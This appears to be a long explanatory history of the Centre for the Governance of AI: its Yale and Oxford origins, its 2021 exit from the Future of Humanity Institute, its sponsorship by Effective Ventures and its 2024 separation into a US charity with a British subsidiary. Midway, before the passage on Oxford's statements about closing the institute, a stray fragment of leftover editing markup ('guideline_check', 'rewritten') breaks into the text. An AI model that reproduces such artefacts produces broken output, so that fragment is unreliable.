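# How the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit

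## GovAI before 2021 and how a university research centre works

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit that studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle artificial intelligence, and trains people to work on the subject. From 2018 to 2021 it was a research centre at the University of Oxford, within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues studied risks to humanity's long-term future. GovAI left the university in 2021 and relaunched as a nonprofit on 28 October that year. Its founder and first director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, took a senior job at the AI company DeepMind the same year.

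*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the field, defined its subject as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Dafoe distinguished this from AI safety, the technical study of how to build such systems. Governance concerns the institutions around them, including the incentives, training and resources of the people who build and use AI. He divided the research into the likely course of the technology; the politics among firms, governments and publics; and what an ideal system of governance would contain. He focused on extreme risks, including war between great powers, lasting totalitarian rule and AI systems whose aims conflict with human values.

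GovAI researched these questions and advised decision-makers on the results. In 2018 its researchers were studying China's AI strategy, relations between AI firms and governments, technology races, and the worldwide distribution of AI talent and hardware, according to *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018). Jade Leung, one of the researchers, told Creighton that the team did not yet have robust policy recommendations for the near term. Creighton was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit that gave GovAI money, so the article is not a disinterested account.

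### From Yale to Oxford

The work began at Yale University, where Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science. His Global Politics of AI Research Group started there in 2016. Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, was a founding member. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay by one of Dafoe's students in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, credits his Global Politics of AI seminar with introducing the subject. It also thanks Leung, Carrick Flynn, Matthijs Maas, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot, who all appear in GovAI's annual reports.

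Dafoe worked at both Yale and Oxford for a time. The host of a 2017 conference in Boston introduced him as a Yale professor who was also a research associate at FHI, where he was helping to build a group on AI politics and policy. In the last quarter of that year, FHI launched the Governance of AI Program with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). Creighton traces the Oxford side further back, to Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center of 2015, which GovAI omits from its own list of predecessors.

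The Governance of AI Program took the name "Center for the Governance of AI" in 2018. In its annual report for that year, GovAI said it chose the new name partly to signal its past and planned growth. Both names stayed in use for a while. Dafoe's research agenda carried the new one on 27 August 2018, but Creighton's article of 30 August still used "Governance of AI Program". "GovAI" was the short form of both.

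GovAI dates its founding to 2018, when the Oxford programme became a centre. It gives that date in the history on its website, and its staff gave it in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the departure from Oxford. Both accounts name the Yale group of 2016 and the Oxford programme of 2017 as predecessors, so the research is about two years older than the centre. GovAI was not a legal entity at Yale or Oxford, so neither 2016 nor 2018 is the date of a legal founding.

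### What a centre inside a university is

A research centre at a university is normally a group of researchers with a shared subject, a name and a director. Under the University of Essex's *Policy and Procedures for Approving and Monitoring Research Institutes and Centres* (2022), for example, a centre should be recognizable and able to develop an identity, and it may sit within one department or span several. Essex distinguishes externally funded centres, which have to satisfy their funders, from centres that the university funds in whole or in part. GovAI resembled the externally funded kind, because the funders it thanked in its annual reports were foundations and research councils.

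None of this gives a centre legal personality, which is the capacity to employ people, own money and make contracts in its own name. At Oxford the university has that capacity, as a corporation formally named the Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford. In February 2021, for example, the Cabinet Office wanted to pay for a research assistant on a Covid-19 project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The letter, Crown Commercial Service's *Award of contract for the Provision of Covid-19 Blavatnik Dedicated OxCGRT Research* (2021), went to the corporation, not to the school or the project.

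A centre's director cannot normally sign such a contract. The University of Oxford's financial regulations give authority over research contracts to four officers: the Vice-Chancellor, the Registrar, the Chief Financial Officer and the Executive Director of Research Services. Anyone else needs one of them to delegate that authority. A central team also negotiates the contracts. The university's *Job Description* for a research contracts specialist covers funding agreements, collaborations, studentships and confidentiality terms for departments across the university.

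The university also employs a centre's staff and legally holds its grants, even where a funder has one team in mind. GovAI was part of FHI, which belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. In *2a. AI Governance and Ethics*, Dafoe and Prunkl (2020) gave the faculty as their affiliation at an Oxford seminar. In 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded £13.3 million to FHI as a whole. GovAI wanted to hire more researchers than its recruitment process could handle, and had to work with FHI's operations staff to expand that process.

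A centre's status can also depend on one person. The University of Oxford's *Application form for the creation of a new Research Centres* requires applicants for a centre in the Medical Sciences Division to name a lead investigator and that person's department. The form is only a parallel, because GovAI was in another part of the university. But according to the 2021 announcement, Oxford told GovAI that its status as an affiliated centre depended on Dafoe's appointment, which he could not combine with a post at DeepMind.

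Oxford does have a procedure for giving a project its own legal entity. Bardell (2018), in *New legal entity approval and implementation process*, describes it in a working draft for the university's administration:

- The project's sponsor shows that outside money covers the full cost, that the activity supports education and research, that everyone has declared their conflicts of interest, and that the venture is likely to succeed.
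- A steering group of lawyers, finance staff and company secretaries weighs the tax position, the risks and the possibility of using a company that the university already owns.
- If the group sees no need for a new entity, it advises the sponsor on how to run the project within existing university structures.
- If it does see a need, the proposal goes to a senior committee of the university for approval.

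An entity that passes becomes a university subsidiary and reports to the same committee. GovAI could have become a separate legal entity this way, but it would still have answered to Oxford.

Two common structures for a research group outside a university are the fiscally sponsored project and the independent charity. A fiscally sponsored project has no legal entity of its own, so a registered charity, the fiscal sponsor, employs its staff and holds its money. An independent charity has its own board, employs its own staff and holds its own money. GovAI had a fiscal sponsor when it relaunched in 2021 and later became an independent charity.

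| | Centre inside a university | Fiscally sponsored project | Independent charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The university | The sponsor | The charity |
| Who holds the money | The university | The sponsor | The charity |
| Who can overrule the director | The host institute, the faculty and the university's officers | The sponsor's board | The charity's own board |

A sponsored project is legally as dependent on its host as a university centre is, but in practice the hosts' rules differ. A university applies its own procedures for academic appointments, pay and contracts to every unit, while a sponsor can agree terms with each project, within the limits of charity law.

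### GovAI in 2020

In its annual report for 2020, its last full year at Oxford, GovAI counted nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Affiliates are researchers whom GovAI lists but other organizations employ. In 2020 those organizations included OpenAI, DeepMind, GitHub and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
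|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Affiliates and collaborators | No figure | 16 | 21 |
| Major reports | No separate figure | 1 | 2 |
| Academic publications | No separate figure | 9 | 15 |
| Opinion pieces | No separate figure | 4 | 5, including blog posts |
| Fellows | Programme not yet open | 5 | 7 |

For 2018, GovAI reported only its total number of research outputs, which it put at more than ten. It described its five researchers that year as full-time but did not use that term in later headcounts, so some of the growth from five to nine may come from a looser definition.

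Six of the nine academic publications that GovAI listed for 2019 were papers that a conference had accepted for February 2020, and five of those six appear again in the list for 2020. The two years together therefore produced 22 different reports and publications, not 27. Of the 17 items for 2020, four were still forthcoming and two were papers that GovAI issued itself. Another item, on how AI developers can make their claims verifiable, came from a project led by OpenAI researchers. Of its 59 authors, three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates.

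Dafoe wrote or co-wrote at least 13 of those 17 items, so GovAI depended on him for much of its published research as well as for its status at Oxford.

The two major reports of 2020 show the range of GovAI's work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote mostly with DeepMind researchers, argues for research on machines that can cooperate with people and with each other. *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI companies promise in advance to share their profits widely if those profits become extremely large. Other papers covered the risks of publishing AI research, American public opinion and the meaning of a "strategic" asset. A few, such as a study of women's suffrage and peace, were not about AI and came out of Dafoe's earlier field, international relations.

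GovAI also held five public webinars, including one with the economists Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle and Joseph Stiglitz. It helped organize two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its fellowship for newcomers to the field accepted seven people, about 5% of applicants. Direct policy work was a small part of its activity. GovAI listed one formal submission to a public authority, a response to the European Commission's white paper on AI.

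GovAI compiled all these figures itself. Anyone can check the publications by title, but the headcounts are harder to verify. The 2020 annual report contains no budget, so it provides no baseline for spending.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- **2016:** Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group starts at Yale.
- **July 2017:** Dafoe completes the first draft of his research agenda.
- **Last quarter of 2017:** FHI launches the Governance of AI Program.
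- **March 2018:** The programme publishes *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by Jeffrey Ding.
- **2018:** The programme becomes the Centre for the Governance of AI.
- **27 August 2018:** Dafoe releases version 1.0 of the research agenda.
- **Summer 2019:** The first five GovAI fellows arrive.
- **June 2021:** GovAI becomes independent of Oxford, by the dating of the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry.
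- **28 October 2021:** GovAI relaunches as a nonprofit.
- **5 January 2022:** GovAI publishes its review of 2021.
- **April 2024:** FHI closes, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.
- **June 2025:** GovAI opens a new office in London.
- **By 2026:** GovAI is a charity of its own, separate from its fiscal sponsor.
- **2026:** Dafoe is a GovAI affiliate and a director at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page.

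## Why GovAI left Oxford, and what happened to the groups that stayed

GovAI left Oxford after its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind and the university told GovAI that he could not hold both jobs. GovAI's staff gave this explanation in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, along with some longer-standing reasons for preferring a nonprofit. Three years later, Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, wrote in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), that GovAI left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. Both accounts can be true, but only Sandberg's makes the university's administration the main cause.

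### The trigger and the background reasons

According to GovAI's website, Dafoe was an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford when he founded the centre in 2018. By GovAI's account, the centre's status depended on that appointment, so the existing arrangement would end if Dafoe took the DeepMind job. GovAI says it chose to become a nonprofit in response, and that Oxford did not order it to leave.

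Once GovAI was a nonprofit outside the university, Dafoe could work for DeepMind and still help to run it, which solved the problem that had prompted the move. The 2021 announcement named him as a future co-leader. A reader commented under the announcement that this looked like a severe conflict of interest.

As background reasons for leaving, GovAI also said that it expected a nonprofit to have much lower administrative overhead and more room for new activities, and that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

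GovAI gave overhead as a reason for leaving but published no figures on it, so this was a forecast. It was more specific about new activities in its relaunch post, where it promised a conference and research prizes for students and said it might try grantmaking and scholarships. Its point about members was true of the affiliates, who worked at several institutions, but the centre itself was part of FHI.

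All three reasons would also have applied in 2020, but GovAI did not leave then. It had thought about a nonprofit before, but as a way to support the "longtermist" AI governance community, meaning people who give great moral weight to the far future. That nonprofit could have existed alongside the Oxford centre. The three reasons explain why a nonprofit looked attractive once the centre had to change, but GovAI left when it did because of Dafoe's new job.

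GovAI was also looking for money, board members and staff at the time, and it published the announcement on a forum whose readers could provide them. It therefore had good reason to present the exit as an opportunity and little reason to complain about Oxford in public.

### Oxford's position on second jobs

GovAI did not name the rule that Oxford applied to Dafoe. Universities commonly let academics do some outside work, with permission and within time limits, but a senior job at a company would usually exceed those limits.

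Oxford seems to have accepted double roles for some other staff, at least with a small nonprofit in the same building as FHI. In the announcement, GovAI said it expected five people from FHI to play prominent parts in the new organization, "pending university approval": Toby Ord, Ben Garfinkel, Alexis Carlier, Toby Shevlane and Anne le Roux. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was GovAI's acting director while still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team, and Ord had joined GovAI's advisory board.

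Dafoe's case was different because DeepMind had a commercial interest in the rules that GovAI studied, and Oxford had tied a research centre to his post. Either fact could explain the refusal, or he could simply have been unable to do two senior jobs at once. GovAI did not say which reason mattered.

Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, now works at Google DeepMind but is again affiliated with Oxford, as a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a newer group there. Visiting fellows are normally guests without a professor's salary or duties, so his fellowship does not show that Oxford would have let a DeepMind employee lead a research centre in 2021.

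### The alternatives

In its announcement, GovAI discussed only the nonprofit option. It did not say whether it had considered a new academic director, absorption into FHI or a move to another university. The discussion of those options below is inference, based mostly on the conditions at FHI and the ways out that FHI's own staff later considered.

A new academic director would have kept GovAI at Oxford if the university had agreed to attach the centre to that person's post. An outside candidate would have needed a senior appointment through a faculty that had recently stopped FHI from hiring. The candidate's discipline could also have been an obstacle. AI governance draws heavily on political science, law and economics, and Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior hires from disciplines that belonged to another faculty. GovAI had an internal successor, Garfinkel,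 but he was a research fellow, and Oxford may have wanted a more senior academic.

GovAI was already part of FHI, so absorbing it fully into the institute would have required less change. Its researchers could have given up the separate name and status and kept their jobs. Something like this happened on a small scale, since FHI still had an AI governance team when GovAI relaunched. But a team inside FHI would have faced the same limits on hiring and fundraising as the rest of the institute.

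Another part of Oxford might have taken GovAI in. FHI's senior staff later discussed joining one of the colleges and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (*Asterisk*, November 2024). Neither plan succeeded, and some staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to Physics, though Ough presents no proof.

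Other universities had suitable hosts, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012 with a former FHI administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. But a move to Cambridge would have subjected GovAI to another university's rules and raised the question of Dafoe's dual appointment again. It would also have done little for a network spread over many institutions.

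Dafoe could also have turned down the DeepMind post, or taken it and cut his ties with GovAI. GovAI mentioned neither possibility. Of these options, only the nonprofit clearly let him keep a leading role in GovAI while working at DeepMind.

### FHI's dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money for three years. Just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff, and GovAI grew into its largest team. Most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, but the Faculty of Philosophy handled its appointments and grants.

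Sandberg describes a conflict between FHI, which wanted to move fast, and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

FHI also had trouble accepting and spending large grants. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but according to Sandberg much of it remained unspent. He blames the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and the freezes that followed. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, told Ough that he had led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19 and found a donor willing to pay for its expansion. The university could not easily accept the grant, partly because it would have paid for outside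 software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

The faculty had its own complaints, but most public information about them comes from former FHI staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough lists small offences: staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card FHI had bought for a visitor, so the faculty paid the monthly charges.

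Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. An institute could therefore satisfy its donors with work that disappointed the faculty.

Some of the criticism came from within FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom says it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Sandberg concedes in the final report that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford.

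These admissions make Sandberg's report more credible on FHI's side of the quarrel, but he was an insider, and he says himself that the report is neither complete nor unbiased. The university has not published an account of comparable length. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined an interview with Ough, and the university answered detailed questions by repeating its earlier statement about the closure.

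### The freeze and the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said that the faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. He says the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, so FHI may have hired a few people after it began. All the former staff he interviewed believed that Oxford meant the measures to throttle the institute, though their belief cannot establish the faculty's motive.

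The freeze was especially damaging because FHI's researchers usually had contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that FHI extended only about 30% of them after the first term. Short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but FHI needed a steady supply of recruits to replace those who left. Once hiring stopped, it would shrink even if the faculty dismissed nobody. By June 2022, its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

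In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contact with his colleagues. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

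text's source title, if any, and the title has none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Oxford said little about its reasons. In the statement the Oxford Times printed, a spokesperson said the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue work in the field. A shorter statement, in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Neither statement mentioned the freeze.

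Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played a part, and Oxford said no. The university has not contradicted him. *Cherwell*, Oxford's student newspaper, gave more space to the institute's critics, including the philosopher Émile Torres, who called its ideas a "noxious ideology". Torres's criticism may have made FHI harder to defend within the university, but the freeze began more than two years before the email became public.

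### Whether the freeze pushed GovAI out

GovAI's announcement did not mention the freeze, but it plausibly had some influence on the decision to leave. FHI lost its freedom to hire and raise money in 2020, and GovAI, which was part of FHI and recruited through the same institute and faculty, announced its exit in 2021.

GovAI wrote in its annual report for 2021 that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development. This also fits the explanation, since hiring and fundraising were the two activities frozen at FHI. However, GovAI did not make that connection itself, and most groups leaving a large university would expect more freedom in both.

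Only Sandberg says that GovAI left to escape bureaucracy, and he says it twice in FHI's final report. He worked at FHI throughout the period and could see how the restrictions affected its teams. But he was not one of GovAI's leaders, and he wrote after the faculty had decided to close his institute. Neither passage mentions Dafoe's new job, which GovAI said at the time had prompted the move.

GovAI's silence is weak evidence against him, because it would probably have avoided a public quarrel with Oxford whatever it thought of the freeze. When it announced the move, it still needed Oxford's approval for several people to take part, and at the relaunch its acting director still had a post at FHI. In its 2021 report, GovAI thanked the university and FHI for an "excellent initial home".

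Both explanations are probably partly right. Dafoe's job forced a decision in 2021, and the freeze made the options inside Oxford worse. GovAI could hardly recruit a new academic director while FHI could not hire, and merging with the rest of FHI would have left it under the same restrictions. GovAI might still have become a nonprofit without the freeze, so that Dafoe could keep a role. If Dafoe had stayed, it might have put up with the freeze for longer, as other teams at FHI did.

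### The Global Priorities Institute and the Uehiro centre

FHI caused some of its own problems, so its closure alone doesn't show whether Oxford was a bad home for this kind of research. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, is a useful comparison. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It was also part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and by 2021 it had offices in the same building as FHI and GovAI.

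GPI operated more like a conventional academic institute. Its researchers published in established journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophical Studies*. It held 20 academic workshops and ran a programme that prepared young economists for doctoral study. In 2024, Ough noted that GPI had survived under the same bureaucracy and called the institute "more academically legible" than FHI.

GPI could also still raise money. After supporting it in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants, totalling £2,395,000, for its operating costs. The money went through both Oxford and Effective Ventures, the charity that became GovAI's fiscal sponsor, so GPI could draw on an outside charity while remaining a university institute. GovAI might have tried a similar arrangement, but it would still have needed an appointment that satisfied Oxford.

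Ough's comparison is now out of date. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. It gave no reason on its closing page, but said that interested researchers would continue parts of the work. GPI could have closed because of money, staffing, the university's priorities or its own choice, so the closure is not evidence that the faculty treated GPI as it had treated FHI.

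An older group, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, survived and is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Founded in 2003, it shared offices with FHI in its early years and worked on some of the same questions, including the ethics of human enhancement. According to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*, Professor Crisp led it for three years through the change from centre to institute before Professor Douglas took over.

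| Group | Founded | Position at Oxford | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uehiro centre | 2003 | Practical ethics centre and early host of FHI | Continues as the Uehiro Oxford Institute |
| FHI | 2005 | Institute in the Faculty of Philosophy | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| GovAI | 2018 | Centre within FHI | Left in 2021 and continues as a nonprofit |
| GPI | 2018 | Institute in the Faculty of Philosophy | Closed at the end of July 2025 |

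Four groups are too few to support a general rule, and they differed in subject, funding and relations with the university. But the Uehiro centre's survival shows that Oxford could sustain a group with related interests. FHI and GPI show that neither large grants nor a good publication record guaranteed a permanent place.

### Whether GovAI would have closed with FHI

If GovAI had stayed as a team within FHI, its Oxford posts would probably have ended by April 2024. The faculty's decision in late 2023 covered all remaining FHI staff, and no team is known to have been exempted. GovAI would also have been under the freeze for the preceding three years, so the team might have been much smaller by then.

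FHI might have fared differently if GovAI had stayed, since GovAI was its largest team when it left. A bigger FHI with more policy work might have found stronger defenders within the university. But it would also have needed more administration, and Oxford's reported reason for closing FHI was a lack of capacity to manage it.

GovAI would have had better prospects as a separate centre elsewhere in Oxford. The university did not object to the subject, and Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across the university's faculties. But GovAI would have needed a new host and an academic appointment to replace Dafoe's. FHI looked for a new host within Oxford and did not find one.

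In 2021, the freeze gave GovAI's leaders enough reason to doubt whether GovAI could grow where it was, though they could not have known that the faculty would close FHI three years later. Bostrom came to a similar view of his own institute, telling Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020.

If GovAI had stayed at Oxford and lost its posts there, its researchers could still have continued their work by setting up a nonprofit in 2023 or 2024, as long as enough of them had stayed together and a funder had supported them. Staying would therefore more probably have led to two or three years of restricted hiring, followed by a later and more hurried exit. But GovAI might not have left even then. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving the university, but were reluctant to give up a connection they valued.

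## Independence in two steps, from a fiscal sponsor to its own charity

When GovAI left Oxford in October 2021, it had no legal entity of its own. It became a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity later renamed Effective Ventures (EV), and completed its separation from EV on 15 November 2024. It now consists of a US charity and a British company that the charity controls.

### The sponsorship

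EV was the legal home of several projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. These projects included the careers service 80,000 Hours and a community-building group that still uses the name Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI's new host, EV, shared premises at Trajan House in Oxford with its old host, FHI, and with the Global Priorities Institute.

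GovAI said on its website that the sponsorship was temporary and let it operate while it finished becoming an independent registered charity. It also said it ran autonomously from EV's other projects. Legally, however, GovAI was part of EV, which employed its staff and held its money.

EV kept that money in a restricted fund. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* lists the fund at £2,151,938 on 1 July 2022 and £1,127,250 two years later. A charity may spend a restricted fund only on the purpose the money was given for, so EV could not, for example, use GovAI's grants to pay for 80,000 Hours. But EV still legally owned the money, because the fund was only an entry in its books.

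Some money moved between GovAI and other parts of EV. In the year to June 2024, GovAI returned £166,235 to EA Funds, a grantmaking project at EV, because it had not spent all of a grant for one employee's costs. It also contributed £6,500 to the running of Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that EV had bought for conferences. EV charged its projects for the central services they used and deducted some of those charges from each project's reported income, so GovAI's income in EV's accounts does not include everything donors gave.

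### Who had the final say

GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, made the final decisions, except on matters better suited to the advisory board or EV's trustees. The advisory board had members from academia, industry, philanthropy and policy. GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations but acknowledged that they were "not yet binding". EV's trustees had authority over GovAI until it became independent.

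The trustees had this authority because charity law made them responsible for everything EV did. They left daily operations to the chief executive and the director of each project, and in early 2023 they adopted a formal scheme that set out these delegated powers. But they could not transfer their legal responsibility for GovAI's staff and money to an outside advisory board. If the two boards had disagreed about a large contract or a dismissal, the trustees' decision would have prevailed.

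EV's trustees had final authority over GovAI, though there is no known case of them overruling it. GovAI had no formal say in who the trustees were, since the existing ones elected new ones. From late March 2024 EV had three trustees, all of whom had joined since May 2023, so nearly the whole board had changed in less than a year. Two people who served as trustees in that period, Claire Zabel and Eli Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of both EV and GovAI.

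### FTX and the Charity Commission's inquiry

Sharing a legal entity also exposed GovAI to problems unrelated to its own work. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the FTX Foundation, a major donor to EV, filed for bankruptcy protection that month. EV lost a source of future grants and faced possible claims for money it had already received. It settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate for £3,340,021, and the estate released it from all possible claims.

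The claim was against Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that held GovAI's money, but the accounts give no sign that GovAI paid any of the settlement. In the year of the settlement, EV recorded spending of £3,340,021 from a separate item called "Ringfenced Funds", and no such charge to GovAI's fund.

FTX's collapse did hurt other projects. Project Solve, which tried to interest young people in global problems, closed because FTX was its only funder. EV wrote that the projects affected by the bankruptcy had all found other funding or adjusted their plans, but did not name GovAI among them. GovAI's fund shrank by about £920,000 in the year of the collapse because its spending exceeded its income, and the accounts do not link this to FTX.

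In December 2022 the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV, and it published its report in May 2024. By EV's account, the Commission found that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's funds and had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. EV had an interest in a favourable summary, but anyone could check it against the published report.

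While the inquiry was open, EV listed damage to its reputation among its main risks and hired public relations consultants. Such damage could also have hurt GovAI, which was seeking influence with the British government, but the inquiry did not stop it from lending staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. Neither GovAI nor EV reported that GovAI lost a grant, hire or partnership because of FTX or the inquiry.

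### EV's decision to give up its projects

The best-documented effect of EV's troubled years on GovAI came in November 2023, when EV's trustees decided to turn every project EV sponsored into an independent organization. They expected this to take one to two years. EV would take on no new projects and eventually wind down.

EV's stated reason was that separate organizations would best serve its charitable purposes. The FTX crisis seems likely to have contributed too, because EV listed the decision under governance problems in its account of risks, next to the recruitment of new trustees and the scheme of delegation. EV did not say that FTX had caused the decision.

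GovAI had probably planned to leave anyway. It described the sponsorship as temporary in an undated text that refers to Dafoe's employer as "DeepMind", which became Google DeepMind in April 2023. This suggests that GovAI wrote the text before the trustees' decision. But GovAI had not set a public date for independence, and after November 2023 it could not stay with EV indefinitely.

GovAI took about a year to leave its fiscal sponsor. The philanthropic adviser Longview and the course provider BlueDot Impact had already left in February 2024, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, followed in August. 80,000 Hours, the research group Forethought and the teen fellowship Non-Trivial left between February and April 2025.

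EV shrank quickly as its projects left. Its income fell from about £62 million in the year to June 2023 to £12.1 million two years later, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. It wrote down the value of Wytham Abbey by £8.6 million and sold the house for £6 million in November 2025. In early 2026 EV expected to finish separating from its projects within the year and to close in 2026 or later. GovAI had left long before, and the loss on the house fell on a fund that had never belonged to GovAI.

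### The US charity and its British subsidiary

The parent organization is Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., which GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) shortens to GovAI US. Its US employer identification number, a federal tax ID, is 99-4000294. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* gives it a New York address and lists it as a 501(c)(3) charity. That tax status lets American donors deduct their gifts, limits the charity's lobbying and forbids it from campaigning for political candidates.

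GovAI UK is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the US charity wholly controls GovAI UK, which ensures that both operate exclusively for purposes allowed under section 501(c)(3). GovAI's researchers in Britain therefore work within limits set by American tax law, including when they advise the British government.

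This differs from what GovAI expected during the sponsorship, which was to become a registered charity with a board of trustees. EV had both a company number and a charity number, while GovAI gives only a company number, 15883729, for its British subsidiary, GovAI UK, and calls it a company. GovAI is now a charity in the American sense, but its description does not show that GovAI UK is a registered British charity.

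Dafoe and one other member left the advisory board at the transition, and the remaining members became the US charity's board of directors, whose decisions now bind GovAI. GovAI UK has its own board, which at the end of 2024 had one of the US directors and two GovAI employees. Those employees worked under Garfinkel, so the British board provided little outside oversight of management. The US board, which had five directors and no GovAI staff, was responsible for that oversight.

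| | During the sponsorship | Since the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal employer | EV | GovAI US or GovAI UK |
| Holder of the money | EV, in a restricted fund | GovAI's own entities |
| Final authority | EV's trustees | The board of GovAI US |
| Role of GovAI's own board | To recommend | To decide |
| Who chose new members of the governing board | EV's existing trustees | GovAI's existing directors |

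GovAI's directors choose their fellow directors, much as EV's trustees chose theirs. Independence removed the outside body that could overrule GovAI, but it did not give staff, donors or the public a vote.

### Dating the separation

GovAI set up its entities before it left EV. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) still described the separation as a task for the rest of 2024 and gave plans for an entity in each country. The report warned that the process would need careful coordination and a lot of staff time.

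The British company was incorporated on 7 August 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI (15883729)*. The register lists it as a non-trading company, which fits its first three months, when EV was still running GovAI's work. GovAI also established the US charity in 2024, and its report on that year, written in early 2025, describes the charity as a 501(c)(3) organization.

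Effective Ventures (EV) reported that GovAI completed its exit on 15 November 2024, and repeated the date in the next year's accounts. This is better evidence than GovAI's own report, which gives only the year, because EV was giving up control and its auditors found the trustees' report consistent with the financial statements.

The accounts are less clear about how the money moved. GovAI's fund at EV fell from £1,127,250 to nothing in the year to June 2025. EV recorded £1,402,609 of spending from it, although GovAI was a sponsored project for only the first four and a half months. That would be about £312,000 a month, compared with £204,000 a month in the previous year.

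Part of the increase may be money that Effective Ventures (EV) handed over to the new entities, but GovAI had also been hiring. EV named two other departing projects, Giving What We Can's British entity and Non-Trivial, among its grant recipients that year, but not GovAI. The accounts show that EV no longer held money for GovAI by the end of June 2025, but not how much it had passed on.

The transfer of staff is hard to trace for a similar reason. EV's average number of employees fell from 109 to 68, but EV did not break the figure down by project, and several other projects left in the same year. GovAI wrote that each of its entities now had its own staff and that the separation had not disrupted its programmes. GovAI had hired an operations team to take over administration from EV.

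### Why the parent is American

In its report on the separation, GovAI did not explain why it put its parent entity in the United States after six years in Oxford. Any answer is an inference from its plans and finances at the time.

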